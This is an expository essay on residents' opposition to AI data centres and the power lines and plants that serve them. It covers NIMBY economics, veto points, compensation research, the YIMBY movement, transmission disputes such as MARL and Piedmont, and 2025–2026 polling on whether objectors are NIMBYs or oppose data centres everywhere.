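# NIMBY opposition as a constraint on AI data centres and their power supply

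## What NIMBY means and why neighbours can stop a project

NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard", is the common name for residents' opposition to building near their homes. Residents have opposed landfills, prisons, power plants, wind farms, blocks of flats and, more recently, the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence. In Holyoke, Massachusetts, a plan for a 20-megawatt data centre beside the Connecticut River set off weeks of protest in 2026. On 16 June, opponents packed the council chamber and cheered as Holyoke became the first community in the state to ban AI data centres throughout its territory (Gelinas, *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*, 2026).

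Calling the Holyoke protesters NIMBYs describes them, accurately enough, as people resisting a project near their homes. It also accuses them of being willing to accept the same building, and happily use what comes out of it, if it stood near somebody else. Nobody has observed that situation, which is one reason people argue about the word so much.

### The word and its relatives

Several related terms leave out or change the accusation in "NIMBY". A LULU, or "locally unwanted land use", is a facility that society uses but its neighbours do not want, and the term implies no criticism of the objectors. NIABY, "not in anyone's back yard", means opposition to a kind of facility wherever it is built. For example, a person who thinks nuclear power is a mistake opposes a reactor whether it is next door or 500 miles away. BANANA, "build absolutely nothing anywhere near anything", is a taunt for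 people who seem to oppose all development.

In principle, researchers could tell NIMBY from NIABY objectors by seeing who still opposes a project after it moves to another county. But projects seldom move, and a citywide ban like Holyoke's could reflect either kind of opposition.

The earliest known use of the acronym is from February 1979, when the *Daily Press*, a Virginia newspaper, printed the view that the "nimby" syndrome had to go. The paper may have been quoting Joseph A. Lieberman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The full phrase appeared in an environmental journal in February 1980. The *Christian Science Monitor* used it that November and noted that the hazardous-waste industry already did. The early users therefore seem to have been people who needed sites for their projects. In Britain, Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative environment secretary, made the word popular later in the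 decade. It has since become more pejorative, as critics came to blame residents' opposition for high rents and segregated suburbs. The YIMBY movement ("yes in my back yard") took its name in response.

### Concentrated costs, diffuse benefits

Suppose a power plant would cost each of 1,000 neighbours $5,000, in noise, traffic and lower house prices, and would save each of a million customers $20. The neighbours would lose $5 million and the customers would gain $20 million, for a net gain to the region of $15 million. If everyone affected voted on the plant, it would pass by a thousand to one.

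Usually there is a hearing on a weekday evening instead of that vote, and each person decides whether to go. Suppose everyone values the evening at $50. A neighbour with $5,000 at stake should go if his presence raises the chance of stopping the plant by at least one percentage point, since one per cent of $5,000 is $50. A customer with $20 at stake should stay at home even if his presence were certain to decide the matter.

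*Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, 1983) bases its account of siting disputes on this asymmetry. It draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who had shown that people are less likely to act for a group when it is large and each member has little at stake.

One percentage point is still a lot to expect from one person among a thousand, so on the arithmetic alone many neighbours should also stay home and leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. O'Hare and colleagues offered some reasons why neighbours overcome it. An organiser knows exactly where they live. They know one another by sight, often better, and notice who is shirking. They stand to lose something they already have, which weighs more than missing a gain of the same size. They are also easy to present in the press as little people overridden by a faceless bureaucracy. The plant's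 customers have none of these advantages. Their only organised ally with a large stake is the developer, and law and public pressure limit what he can do.

If the plant moves to the next town, another thousand people there stand to lose $5,000 each, so every town can reject a project that nearly everyone wants built somewhere. O'Hare and colleagues recount that New England turned away thirteen oil refineries in about ten years. No single refusal caused the region's lack of refining capacity, and each one looked to somebody involved like a narrow escape from a bad project.

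The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1980 that the country might need as many as 125 new hazardous waste sites. About six years later, developers had not sited a single major facility, according to Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future. Three Massachusetts towns had obtained laws in 1979 to keep such plants out, though only a tiny minority of their citizens opposed processing the waste in proper facilities anywhere. This is about the closest the siting literature comes to direct evidence of NIMBYism in the strict sense.

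If residents fight good projects as hard as bad ones, officials cannot use their protest to tell the two apart. Officials then discount it and give way only to groups strong enough to force them. Been (1993), in *What's fairness got to do with it*, argues that because protest is expensive and politically damaging, the people who choose sites often pick the neighbourhoods least able to protest effectively, where a disproportionate number of residents are poor. On this account, opposition causes many facilities to be built elsewhere rather than not at all.

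### The home as an uninsured asset

In the example the neighbours' loss was certain, but real opponents often fight projects that look harmless, and developers tend to conclude that these opponents are irrational. The Dartmouth economist William Fischel thought so too until he chaired a zoning board hearing in Hanover, New Hampshire, in 1997, which he describes in *Why Are There NIMBYs?* (2001). A local developer wanted to build about a dozen houses on very large lots. The new houses would be better than the existing ones and out of sight of them, and the developer needed only permission to run driveways across some intermittent streams. A neighbour whom Fischel knew to be sensible objected at length, citing floods and the character of the area.

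Fischel argued that the man was worried about the variance of the outcome, not its expected value. Suppose a project has a 95 per cent chance of adding $2,000 to the value of a $300,000 house and a 5 per cent chance of taking $30,000 off it. On average the owner gains $400. An investor with small shares in hundreds of houses would take the bet. A family with one house might well refuse, because it cannot spread the risk, and it cannot insure against changes in the neighbourhood as it can against fire and theft. In 1995, according to survey data that Fischel cites, the typical American household had 66 per cent of its assets in real estate and none in company shares.

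The account explains some things that simple fear of loss does not. Owners of apartment buildings have more money at risk than any single homeowner and could bring their tenants to a hearing, yet they rarely do, because they can spread the risk among many investors. The account also suggests why objectors talk about traffic, schools and air quality instead of money. These all affect house prices, but raising them unites the neighbours and gives officials a public reason to side with them, while talking about one's own finances sounds selfish.

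The evidence for this argument is limited. Fischel admitted that he had no figures for how seldom tenants and landlords object, only ten years on a zoning board and a habit of following land-use disputes. He also considered rival explanations. He doubted that long attachment to a home explained opposition, since newcomers seemed at least as ready to object, and a study of proposed waste sites in Massachusetts had found longtime residents less opposed than recent arrivals. He gave more credit to the well-documented finding that people ask far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But he pointed out that in many disputes nobody is asking the neighbours to give anything up, because the developer wants to use his land under the same rules that allowed their own houses.

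If missing insurance is the problem, someone could sell it. Fischel sketched a contract that would pay owners, when they sell, the difference between the sale price and what the house would have fetched without the project. An insurer can check whether a house has burned down, but it can only estimate what the house would have sold for without the data centre or landfill, because it would have to separate the project's effect from everything else that happened to the town. Some Chicago neighbourhoods ran a version of this scheme to discourage panic selling when their racial make-up changed, though it guaranteed only the nominal price.

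Homeowners also vote in municipal elections about 1.5 times as often as renters, and they own two-thirds of American homes. Fischel calls them "homevoters", and he concluded in the Lincoln Institute's *Faculty Profile* of him that what is rational for the homeowners of one community may not be rational for the region around it.

### Where a project needs consent

Neighbours who oppose a project can stop it because the law requires the developer to obtain consent from several bodies in turn. Each of these is a veto point, where a refusal or a long enough delay can end the project.

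In the United States the first is usually zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. Eight cities had zoning by the end of 1916, 68 more by 1926, and another 1,246 municipalities adopted it in the following decade, after the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Euclid v. Ambler*. Fischel's *An Economic History of Zoning and a Cure for Its Exclusionary Effects* (2001) attributes the timing to trucks and buses. Factories had needed railheads and docks, and apartment builders had needed tram lines, so a homebuyer could avoid both by living a few streets away. Trucks and buses allowed factories and apartments to be built away from those places. Private agreements among owners covered too little land to keep them out, so homeowners used zoning for the protection that insurance could not give them.

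Zoning gives opponents more power when a developer needs the rules changed. If the plan fits the existing rules, officials have limited grounds to refuse it. If the land must be rezoned, elected politicians decide, and they have more freedom to say no. In Salt Lake City, an applicant sought to rezone about 9.6 acres from agricultural to light industrial use. The light industrial zone allows data centres that meet limits on water and use closed-loop cooling, and the planning commission recommended against the rezoning in April 2026 mainly for that reason. In August the council let the proposal go forward on condition that nobody could build a data centre there, although none had been proposed, as Scholl reported in *Data centers won't be allowed on Northpoint land under rezone pitch* (2026).

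After zoning, a project needs permits for things like water, air emissions and wetlands, often from state agencies. Many of these permits involve a public hearing, but officials can still vote yes if the public is hostile. On 18 August 2026, the council of Statesboro, Georgia, approved a rezoning for a future data centre before a standing-room-only crowd while protesters shouted outside. The Statesboro Herald's *'Vote them out'* (2026) took its title from the chant that followed the vote.

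Opponents who lose locally can contest the state licence and then go to court, and O'Hare and colleagues found that they often won at some stage. A developer needs every consent, so opponents only have to block one. If a project needs seven consents and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each, its chance of getting them all is 48 per cent, assuming the decisions are independent. Some states tried to fix this by merging permits and cutting reviews. O'Hare and colleagues judged that such reforms had not worked, partly because residents who saw they were losing chances to object fought harder over those that remained.

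Voters can also create a veto point where there was none. In June 2026 more than 86 per cent of those voting in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on data centres. According to The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026), only another citywide vote can undo it, so a future council that wanted the tax revenue could not lift the ban itself. Dozens of communities voted on restrictions that November, as Whalen noted in *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). These ballots do not quite fit the model of the weekday hearing, in which a handful of neighbours outmanoeuvre an inattentive public. Monterey Park's ban won a large majority in a citywide vote, though the city may still be small compared with the population that uses the computing.

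### Paying the neighbours

The power plant in the example creates $20 million of benefit and $5 million of harm. The obvious remedy is for the winners to pay the losers. If the developer gives each neighbour $5,000 and recovers the money by charging each customer $5, nobody is worse off and every customer still gains $15.

Michael O'Hare, then at MIT, made this case in *Not On My Block You Don't* (1977). Unless neighbours receive payment for losses that the law does not cover, he argued, they will block or stall socially useful projects at each possible site. His reason was less that payment is fair than that it changes what the neighbours have an interest in doing. With two colleagues he later wrote a neighbour's position as a sum:

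expected net cost = Σ (probability × size of each harm) − Σ (probability × value of each benefit) − money received

A developer can reduce the risks and harms to neighbours or compensate for them. Monitoring and safety equipment make accidents less likely, and a cooling tower reduces the harm to a river. A house-price guarantee pays homeowners if their homes lose value, which is the loss Fischel's homeowner fears. New parkland can replace land that the project takes, and cash can compensate for any remaining harm.

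Payment also gives people a reason to negotiate. Suppose a neighbour expects to lose 10 units if the project goes ahead. If compensation is impossible, talking to the developer gains him nothing and signals weakness, so he does best to fight from the start. If a deal might pay him 13 units, he could end up 3 ahead, and talking starts to make sense. The price also helps show whether the project is worth building. If the neighbours' losses exceed the project's benefits, the developer cannot afford to compensate them, and the region avoids a project that would have left it worse off.

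O'Hare proposed finding the right price through an auction among communities. Each would state the sum for which it would take the facility, and the lowest bidder would get the facility and the money. If all 1,000 neighbours had to agree instead, the last to sign could hold out for most of the $15 million surplus, so each would try to be last and the bargain would fail. An auction discourages this because a town that asks too much loses to another town. But a poor town may ask for less because it is poor, and the auction would then lead to the same neighbourhoods as Been's path of least resistance, though they would be paid.

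The best-known evidence against this comes from Switzerland, where the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository in their community. *Crowding-out* (2013), Solving for Pattern's essay on their 1997 paper, reports that 50.8 per cent of the 305 residents in one survey said they would accept the site, but only 24.6 per cent did when money was offered. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent when money was offered. The size of the offer, up to $8,700 per person, made no difference.

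Under O'Hare's formula this should not happen, because money can only lower a neighbour's net cost. The usual explanation is crowding-out, in which people who would have accepted the repository as a civic duty stop seeing it as one when they are offered money. To some the offer feels like a bribe. It may also work as a warning, since a government that offers thousands of dollars a head presumably knows of a serious risk. These were answers to a survey about an unbuilt repository, and people may behave differently when the offer is real. Still, a fall of 26 percentage points in a sample of 305 is hard to attribute to chance.

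Distrust is another obstacle. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationally about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. Nevadans' willingness to accept it depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run it safely. Money does little to ease fears about risk or to build trust. Residents who distrust an agency on safety will not easily believe its promises to guarantee house prices or monitor a site for decades.

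In *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995) asked Swiss people who might be affected by a siting decision how the authorities should make it. They cared most about a fair procedure. Auctions were unpopular, while a large majority approved of giving authority to the affected community, which amounts to giving it the veto that O'Hare hoped to make unnecessary.

In a 2022 working paper from the University of St. Gallen, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues reported a randomised choice experiment on nuclear power and its waste, with a result closer to O'Hare's. The prospect of a repository nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power at all, but economic incentives reduced the effect. The researchers interpreted this reluctance as partly free-riding, meaning that people wanted the electricity without the waste. Payment therefore sometimes works and sometimes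 backfires, and the surveys are less useful for predicting which will happen in a given town.

### The case against the word

Some researchers think the term NIMBY is itself a mistake. Maarten Wolsink, a geographer at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *Invalid theory impedes our understanding* (2006) that NIMBY is an invalid concept that obscures what siting disputes are about. He was responding to a paper that had classified the racial side of protests against asylum centres as "cultural NIMBYism", and he used wind power to criticise the concept. If the backyard theory were right, opposition to wind farms should be stronger closer to the site and where people expect property values to fall. Critics of the theory say research has supported neither prediction. Wolsink puts more weight on fairness, meaning who bears the burden and whether the people affected had a real say. The Swiss answers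 about procedure fit that view fairly well.

Devine-Wright (2009), in *Rethinking NIMBYism*, proposed a different replacement. People form attachments to places, and a place can become part of how they see themselves. A project that clashes with the place's meaning then feels like a threat, and he calls resistance to it "place-protective action". *Fencing in the bay?* applies the same idea to energy projects in landscapes where people seek rest, using a study of 488 residents of two coastal towns near a proposed 750-megawatt offshore wind farm in North Wales. The two towns responded differently. In one, people with a strong attachment to the place tended to see the turbines as industry fencing in a beautiful bay, and opposed them. Researchers who considered only distance and house prices would have had no reason to look for this link between attachment and opposition.

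Burningham made a more modest proposal in *Using the Language of NIMBY*. After a case study of a planned road, she concluded that researchers should study how the parties to a dispute use the word, and should not call people NIMBYs themselves.

Even if these critics are right about motives, much of the economic model still holds, because it never depended on what kind of loss the neighbours feared. If they fear losing a loved stretch of coast rather than $5,000, the loss still falls on a few people who live close together, while the benefit to each other person is still too small to bring them to a hearing on a weekday evening. Opponents still fill the hearing and can still use the same veto points.

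People who object to an unfair process, or to the loss of a particular bay, do not necessarily want the project built near somebody else. Such objections weaken both the NIMBY accusation and the hope that money will generally settle the dispute. O'Hare and colleagues conceded part of this in 1983. They thought opponents were usually as sincere and public-spirited as supporters, and they expected cash offers to fail with opponents of nuclear power, for whom taking the money would mean selling a principle. A say in the decision might win over someone who objects to the procedure, but it will not win over someone who thinks nobody should build the plant at all.

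## The YIMBY movement, from housing to power lines and power plants

Paying the neighbours and giving them a say both leave them largely in control of whether to build. The YIMBY movement wants to give that decision to a government whose voters include the people who would use the building.

### Moving the decision to the state

Supporters of nuclear power were using the term YIMBY in the 1980s, but the present movement began in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s. Technology companies there had created far more jobs than builders had built homes. The technology industry also helped fund the movement's growth, and the payments company Stripe gave $1 million to the lobbying group California YIMBY. Tenants' organisations often distrusted these backers, and some argue that expensive new flats push poorer residents out.

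YIMBYs argue that local vetoes raise rents. If a region gains workers but its towns block new housing, the newcomers bid against existing tenants for the same homes. The costs of building are again concentrated and the benefits diffuse, and most of the people who would have moved into the unbuilt flats live elsewhere, so they cannot vote in the town.

Many of them can vote in state elections. In California, a statewide bill to allow denser housing tends to be more popular across the state than a new block of flats is with its neighbours. The movement's main remedy is therefore pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides local rules.

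The California state senator Scott Wiener tried to override local zoning near public transport in 2018 and again in 2019–20, and failed both times against strong opposition. His third attempt, SB 79, became law on 10 October 2025, as CEQA Developments' *Third Time's a Charm* (2025) recounts. It allows housing on residential, commercial and mixed-use land within half a mile of a major transit stop. According to the law firm Manatt's *SB 79*, cities in urban counties must permit buildings of up to 95 feet and 160 homes an acre at qualifying sites, whatever their own zoning says. The law also extends ministerial approval, under which officials must approve a plan if it meets written standards, without a hearing at which neighbours could stop it.

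SB 79 took effect in cities on 1 July 2026, so it is too early to measure its effect on rents. Evidence from similar earlier changes is mixed but mostly encouraging. After Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building, construction and the supply of homes rose. In Portland, Oregon, 17 years of records show that owners were more likely to develop land after the city relaxed its rules. In Chicago, land prices seem to have risen without any extra building, although the researcher who found this warned against generalising from it. Permission to build raises land values immediately, but rents respond only after somebody builds. Even where new buildings appear to have slowed nearby rent increases, housing generally kept getting less affordable.

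### From flats to power lines

The economics writer Noah Smith applied the argument to nearly everything the United States builds in *The Build-Nothing Country*, a February 2023 post on his blog Noahpinion. He argued that the country could fund housing, transit, solar power, transmission lines and chip factories but could not get them built, because local interests exploited "a thicket of veto points". He compared Americans' option to keep their surroundings unchanged to the cheap fuel some governments give their citizens. He called it a "stasis subsidy", which looks free but which people pay for in higher rents, taxes and electricity bills. *It's bigger than the housing crisis* (Botros, 2023) reported hundreds of replies on Twitter, including Elon Musk's complaint that large construction projects had become almost illegal.

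Smith's examples are better evidence that America builds slowly than that neighbours are the reason. He cited a 77.5 per cent fall in new wind installations in the third quarter of 2022, compared with a year earlier, but the news report he quoted also attributed the fall to supply chains and waits for grid connections. He wrote that NIMBYs were holding up transmission lines, then quoted a passage about power plants waiting roughly four years for approval to connect, twice as long as a decade before. The passage attributed the wait to the number of applications. He attributed the high cost of New York's subway to consultants, oversized stations and poor coordination between agencies.

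By 2024, others were using the housing movement's name, YIMBY, to call for more transmission lines. Marginal Revolution's *We need YIMBY for the U.S. power grid* quoted a report that the country had added 4,000 miles of transmission line in 2013 and was now struggling to add 1,000 a year.

The best-known statement of the broader programme is *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Abundance writers argue that progressives have spent too much effort subsidising scarce things, such as housing and health care, and too little asking why they are scarce. Part of their answer is that regulation makes building slow and expensive. They think climate policy makes the problem urgent, because replacing fossil fuels requires a great deal of new construction.

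The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects that this agenda gives AI firms a convenient way to justify their demand for energy. Data centres use renewable power that could have replaced fossil fuels elsewhere. The institute also sees an uneasy alliance forming between abundance advocates and politicians who cite AI as a reason to burn more gas and coal. It complains that abundance writers have not taken this seriously.

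The objection raises a fair point about who benefits, since a law that speeds up wind farms does not determine whether their output replaces a coal plant or supplies a new data centre. But keeping the vetoes would not reserve the power for households either, and a technology company can probably pay more for scarce electricity than households can. Researchers have tried to measure how much the vetoes matter.

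### How often neighbours oppose wind farms and power lines

In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023) studied 1,184 wind projects in the United States and 231 in Canada from 2000 to 2016. They had people read almost 36,000 news articles about the projects for signs of opposition (protests, lawsuits, attempts to pass restrictive laws, or letters to the editor). They found opposition to 17 per cent of the American projects and 18 per cent of the Canadian ones. Between 2000–2008 and 2009–2016, the rate rose from 13 to 19 per cent in the United States and from 8 to 21 per cent in Canada.

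Few people seem to have taken part in the opposition. Where an article gave the size of a protest, the median was 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada, while polls typically put public support for more wind power above 80 per cent. This roughly fits the account of concentrated costs. Opponents went to court in 68 per cent of the contested American projects. Larger projects attracted more opposition, as did projects in whiter areas of the United States and richer areas of Canada. American projects with some community ownership, which usually shares profits locally, attracted less.

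The 17 per cent figure is probably too low, because the American data over-represented projects close to completion. The researchers checked the data against a separate list and found 25 more contested projects, all but one of them cancelled. Adding those would raise the share only to about 18 per cent, but developers may also have dropped projects that no list recorded. The figures end in 2016, and the researchers expected later ones to be higher. The figures measure how often people objected to projects, not how often they delayed or stopped them.

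*A closer look at the role of litigation and opposition* (Baranoff and Norris, 2024) provides some evidence on outcomes for transmission lines. It covers 37 large American lines that were under full federal environmental review at some point between 2010 and 2020.

| What the line faced | Lines | Delayed | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no opposition | 20 | not counted | not counted |
| Substantial opposition, no lawsuit | 8 | 4 | 1 |
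| Lawsuits as well as other opposition | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Ten of the 37 lines, or 27 per cent, met serious opposition and were delayed or cancelled. The study could not establish that opposition caused each delay or cancellation, and it left out lines that developers abandoned before federal review. Opponents filed 18 lawsuits and won two, both against the same line, which the developer had already built. Courts almost always refused to halt a project while a case continued.

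Lawsuits can delay a power line even when opponents lose, and a late line usually costs more. S&P Global (2025) describes a Midwestern line, proposed at $798 million with a target date of 2020, that eventually cost $1 billion. Some of that increase may be inflation. The line supports 160 new generation projects with a combined capacity of about 17 gigawatts, so its delay affected many power plants.

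Full federal environmental impact statements are rare, but they tend to fall on the long power lines that connect regions. The Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* replies to the abundance writers that these statements make up only about 1 per cent of federal environmental review documents, and that the median time to complete one has fallen from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2. But Manitius, Cavert and Kelly (2024), in *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting*, found that 33 of the 947 lines that entered service between 2010 and 2020 had such a statement, and that these 3.5 per cent of lines made up 26 per cent of the new miles. Their reviews took 4.3 years on average and 11 at the longest. Fifteen of the 33 crossed a state or national border, compared with 54 of all 947.

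### Delays that neighbours do not cause

A power plant that faces no local opposition still has to wait for interconnection, the study and approval it needs to join the grid. The four-year wait that Smith quoted was a 2023 figure for this step. Developers also need transformers, turbines and electricians. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists shortages of equipment and skilled labour alongside local opposition as threats to data centres, including those backed by large technology companies.

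Pavia (2025) told a Senate committee that a lack of permitting expertise in federal agencies and poor coordination between them also hinder power lines. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* followed projects that completed environmental permitting between 2009 and 2023 and found obstacles besides permitting and litigation.

These delays often overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Suppose a solar farm needs two years to win county approval and four years to get a grid connection, and can pursue both at once. Removing all local opposition would not make it open any sooner. If the grid operator cut its wait to one year, county approval would become the cause of the delay.

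### A power line for another state's data centres

The MidAtlantic Resiliency Link (MARL) is a planned power line that would run 107.5 miles from southwestern Pennsylvania to Frederick County, Virginia, mostly through West Virginia. In 2023 PJM, which operates the grid across 13 states, chose the energy company NextEra to build it (Walton, 2026, *West Virginia regulators reject delay in review of NextEra’s MARL project*). NextEra says the project came out of PJM's plans to supply Northern Virginia's data centres and relieve existing lines.

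In *‘This is our livelihood.’*, Johnson (2026) interviewed a couple who bought a retirement cabin in Hampshire County, West Virginia, in 2019 and later learned that the power line would cross their land. Michael Clower, a farmer with 27.31 acres, told the state's Public Service Commission that two of the towers would stand in his hay field.

Losses like these are common in siting disputes, but here county commissioners object too, and on 27 October 2026 two of the three members of the state's Public Service Commission questioned whether the line was needed (News and Sentinel, *PSC questions local property and rate impacts of grid expansion*, 2026). They may still vote for it. The commission finished its hearings that week and should rule by March 2027 (Nolting, *MARL hearings end; review and deliberation next*, 2026).

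The case shows a limit of the YIMBY remedy. Moving a housing decision from a town to California's legislature brings in the renters who would benefit. But the Virginians whose data centres need MARL's power live in another state, so they would still be left out if the decision moved from a county to West Virginia's regulators.

Maryland has a similar dispute over the Piedmont line, a $424 million project that would run 67 miles through three counties on its way from Pennsylvania to Northern Virginia. *As AI drives up electricity demand, rural residents get caught* (Scotten, 2025) quotes one landowner as saying, "They want to use Maryland as an extension cord." The developer, PSEG, asked for a decision by 31 March 2026, but the Maryland Public Service Commission chose a slower timetable (*PSC Sets Schedule for MPRP Case*).

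### Every jurisdiction or just one

A transmission line needs consent from every jurisdiction on its route, while a data centre needs only one place to accept it. Suppose each jurisdiction decides independently. If a line crosses ten jurisdictions and each consents with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten consent is about 35%. If a data centre developer has ten possible sites and each host consents with probability only 0.3, the chance that at least one consents is about 97%.

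chance that the line gets all ten consents = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

chance that the data centre gets at least one = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The data centre does far better than the power line, even though each community that might host it is much more hostile. Its developer can also apply in several places at once, while the builder of a line must route it around any county that refuses, and every detour takes it past new neighbours.

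Both results assume that each town decides independently. But towns copy each other's ordinances, and residents read about victories elsewhere. If all ten towns always made the same decision, the line's chance would rise to 90 per cent and the data centre's would fall to 30 per cent.

For a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose there is an even chance that the public mood across the region turns against data centres. Each town consents with probability 0.05 if the mood is hostile and 0.55 if it is not, which still averages 0.3. The chance that at least one of ten towns consents drops from 97 per cent to 70 per cent. Bans may also spread more easily than approvals, which would reduce the average. A developer with ten candidate sites is therefore less secure than the first calculation suggests, though still much more secure than the builder of a power line.

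### Generating power on the site

Local opposition to a new transmission line can delay a data centre that depends on it. To get power sooner, the owner can try generating it on site, often with gas turbines. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* puts the construction time for a data centre at under a year and for its power infrastructure at up to a decade. On-site generation can avoid the wait for a grid connection and disputes with counties along the line's route, but the owner still has to compete with many other developers for turbines and fuel.

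Gas turbines at a data centre also give neighbours new reasons to object. They are noisy and emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so they generally need an air permit. Musk's company xAI installed turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and ran them without a permit, arguing that temporary units did not need one. Residents and the civil rights group NAACP objected to the pollution in a part of the city that already had heavy industry. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

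In the calculation, a developer with onsite power needs one consent instead of ten, but that consent is harder to get. If turbines cut each host's probability of consent from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten independent sites consents is still 89 per cent. At 0.1, the chance is 65 per cent. A developer would usually accept that trade, unless the air permit or the turbines took as long to arrive as the grid connection.

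### Overriding a local refusal

Individual landowners are the least able to block a power line. Once a state approves a line, the developer can usually compel owners to sell a right of way across their land. TechSpot's *Refuse a data center transmission line on your property* (2026) describes this practice for lines serving data centres. Even before approval, owners may have to let surveyors onto their land. In August 2026 a federal appeals court allowed PSEG to continue its surveys for the Piedmont line over landowners' objections (Condon, 2026, *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules*).

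State regulators can also decide on behalf of the counties. If the ten jurisdictions in the calculation were in three states, and each state consented with probability 0.9, the line's chance of approval would rise from 35 to 73 per cent. A line inside one state needs only one such decision. Nogueras Ramos (2026), in *PUC approves two statewide transmission lines*, reports that Texas regulators approved two very large lines to the west of the state on 28 August 2026 despite an outcry from landowners. Earlier that week, Cobler (2026), in *Industry warns of blackouts, economic woes if Texas overreacts*, reported that regulators and industry had warned that delays in response to the backlash could lead to rolling blackouts.

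Federal regulators can approve a power line that a state has rejected or left undecided for a year, but only within corridors that the Department of Energy has designated as being of national interest. Natural gas pipelines have an easier path, since a single federal certificate covers the whole route. States can still block a pipeline by refusing a water-quality certificate under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. The National Petroleum Council (2025), which advises the energy secretary, has recommended limiting the states' power to do this and changing the rules for environmental lawsuits.

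The Trump administration has concentrated on speeding up federal reviews. Its energy emergency order requires agencies to finish full environmental impact statements within 28 days for certain energy projects, though according to Resources, wind and solar do not qualify. Even with faster federal reviews, a county can still refuse to rezone the land.

Some states have overridden counties on power plants. A 2023 Michigan law lets the state regulator approve large wind and solar farms that local governments would block. Ontario had already done something similar for wind farms, and Stokes and colleagues found opposition at 37 per cent of its projects, the highest rate they report for any region. Physical protest was the most common tactic in Canada, while American opponents relied more on courts and legislation. The researchers describe the Ontario backlash as concentrated and small in scale,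 and wind power grew rapidly there. Residents could no longer block a wind farm, but they could still vote against the government, and support for the governing Liberal Party was lower in the places that opposed projects.

The federal government has looked to its own land for data centres, and in April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites where companies might build them quickly. But a state with the power to overrule a town that refuses data centres can also block them where the town accepts them. In 2026 New York paused new data centres of 50 megawatts or more.

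## Whether opposition to AI data centres is NIMBYism

A statewide pause like New York's keeps large data centres out of every town in the state, which is more than a NIMBY in the strict sense would ask for. Poll questions about distance, purpose and payment are the best guide to how many objectors are NIMBYs in that sense, though opinion changed very quickly over the period of the polling.

### How fast opinion changed

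Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, has had the pollster Embold Research ask voters four times whether they would support or oppose a data centre near where they live. In August 2025, 43 per cent were in favour and 42 per cent against. By May 2026, 21 per cent were in favour and 71 per cent against, as Pluribus News reported. *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026) reports that opposition reached 75 per cent in August 2026, with more than six in ten voters strongly opposed.

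Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also found 71 per cent opposed in March 2026. Gallup based the wording of the data centre question on its question about nuclear power plants. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that opposition has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres built, reports weaker opposition. Its survey of 2,007 adults found 46 per cent opposed and 26 per cent in favour, in the same week of August that Heatmap found 75 per cent opposed. In ITIF's poll 28 per cent took neither side, compared with only 8 per cent in Heatmap's May poll, so people with weak views may count as opponents in Heatmap's polling and as undecided in ITIF's. Heatmap also polled registered voters rather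 than all adults.

The growth in local opposition is more certain than its level. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 per cent in January to 50 per cent in October.

### Would they accept it somewhere else?

In an Economist/YouGov poll from around the start of June 2026, 60 per cent of respondents opposed a data centre in their community and 48 per cent called new data centres bad for the country, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. By the end of August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) put the share who called them bad for the country at 51 per cent.

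The 12-point difference in the June poll is not a reliable measure of how many people are NIMBYs, because the two questions differ. The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) shows that the national question let people answer "neither good nor bad". Someone who is indifferent to data centres in general can still dislike a particular one without wanting it anywhere else.

The totals also don't show how the answers overlap. In June, 22 per cent of adults said that building data centres was good for the country. The published figures are consistent with all or none of them opposing one locally, so the share of adults who are NIMBYs in the strict sense could be anywhere from zero to 22 per cent.

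Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) has a better comparison, because the pollster asked voters whether they supported or opposed building at three distances. The last column is calculated from those results by assuming that everyone who opposes data centres nationally would also oppose one near home.

| Survey | Oppose nationally | Oppose in local area | Oppose near home | Share of those opposed near home who do not oppose nationally |
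|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14% | 26% | 40% | 65% |
| December 2025 | 42% | 52% | 64% | 34% |
| April 2026 | 53% | 65% | 73–74% | about 28% |

In March 2025, most people who objected to a data centre near home did not object to data centres in general. A year later most did, which makes them NIABYs ("not in anyone's backyard"). The calculation counts people with no opinion on data centres nationally as possible NIMBYs, so strict NIMBYs, who support data centres in general but oppose one near home, may be rarer than the last column suggests.

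Support for a national halt is consistent with this change. In Heatmap's May poll, a majority wanted one, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans.

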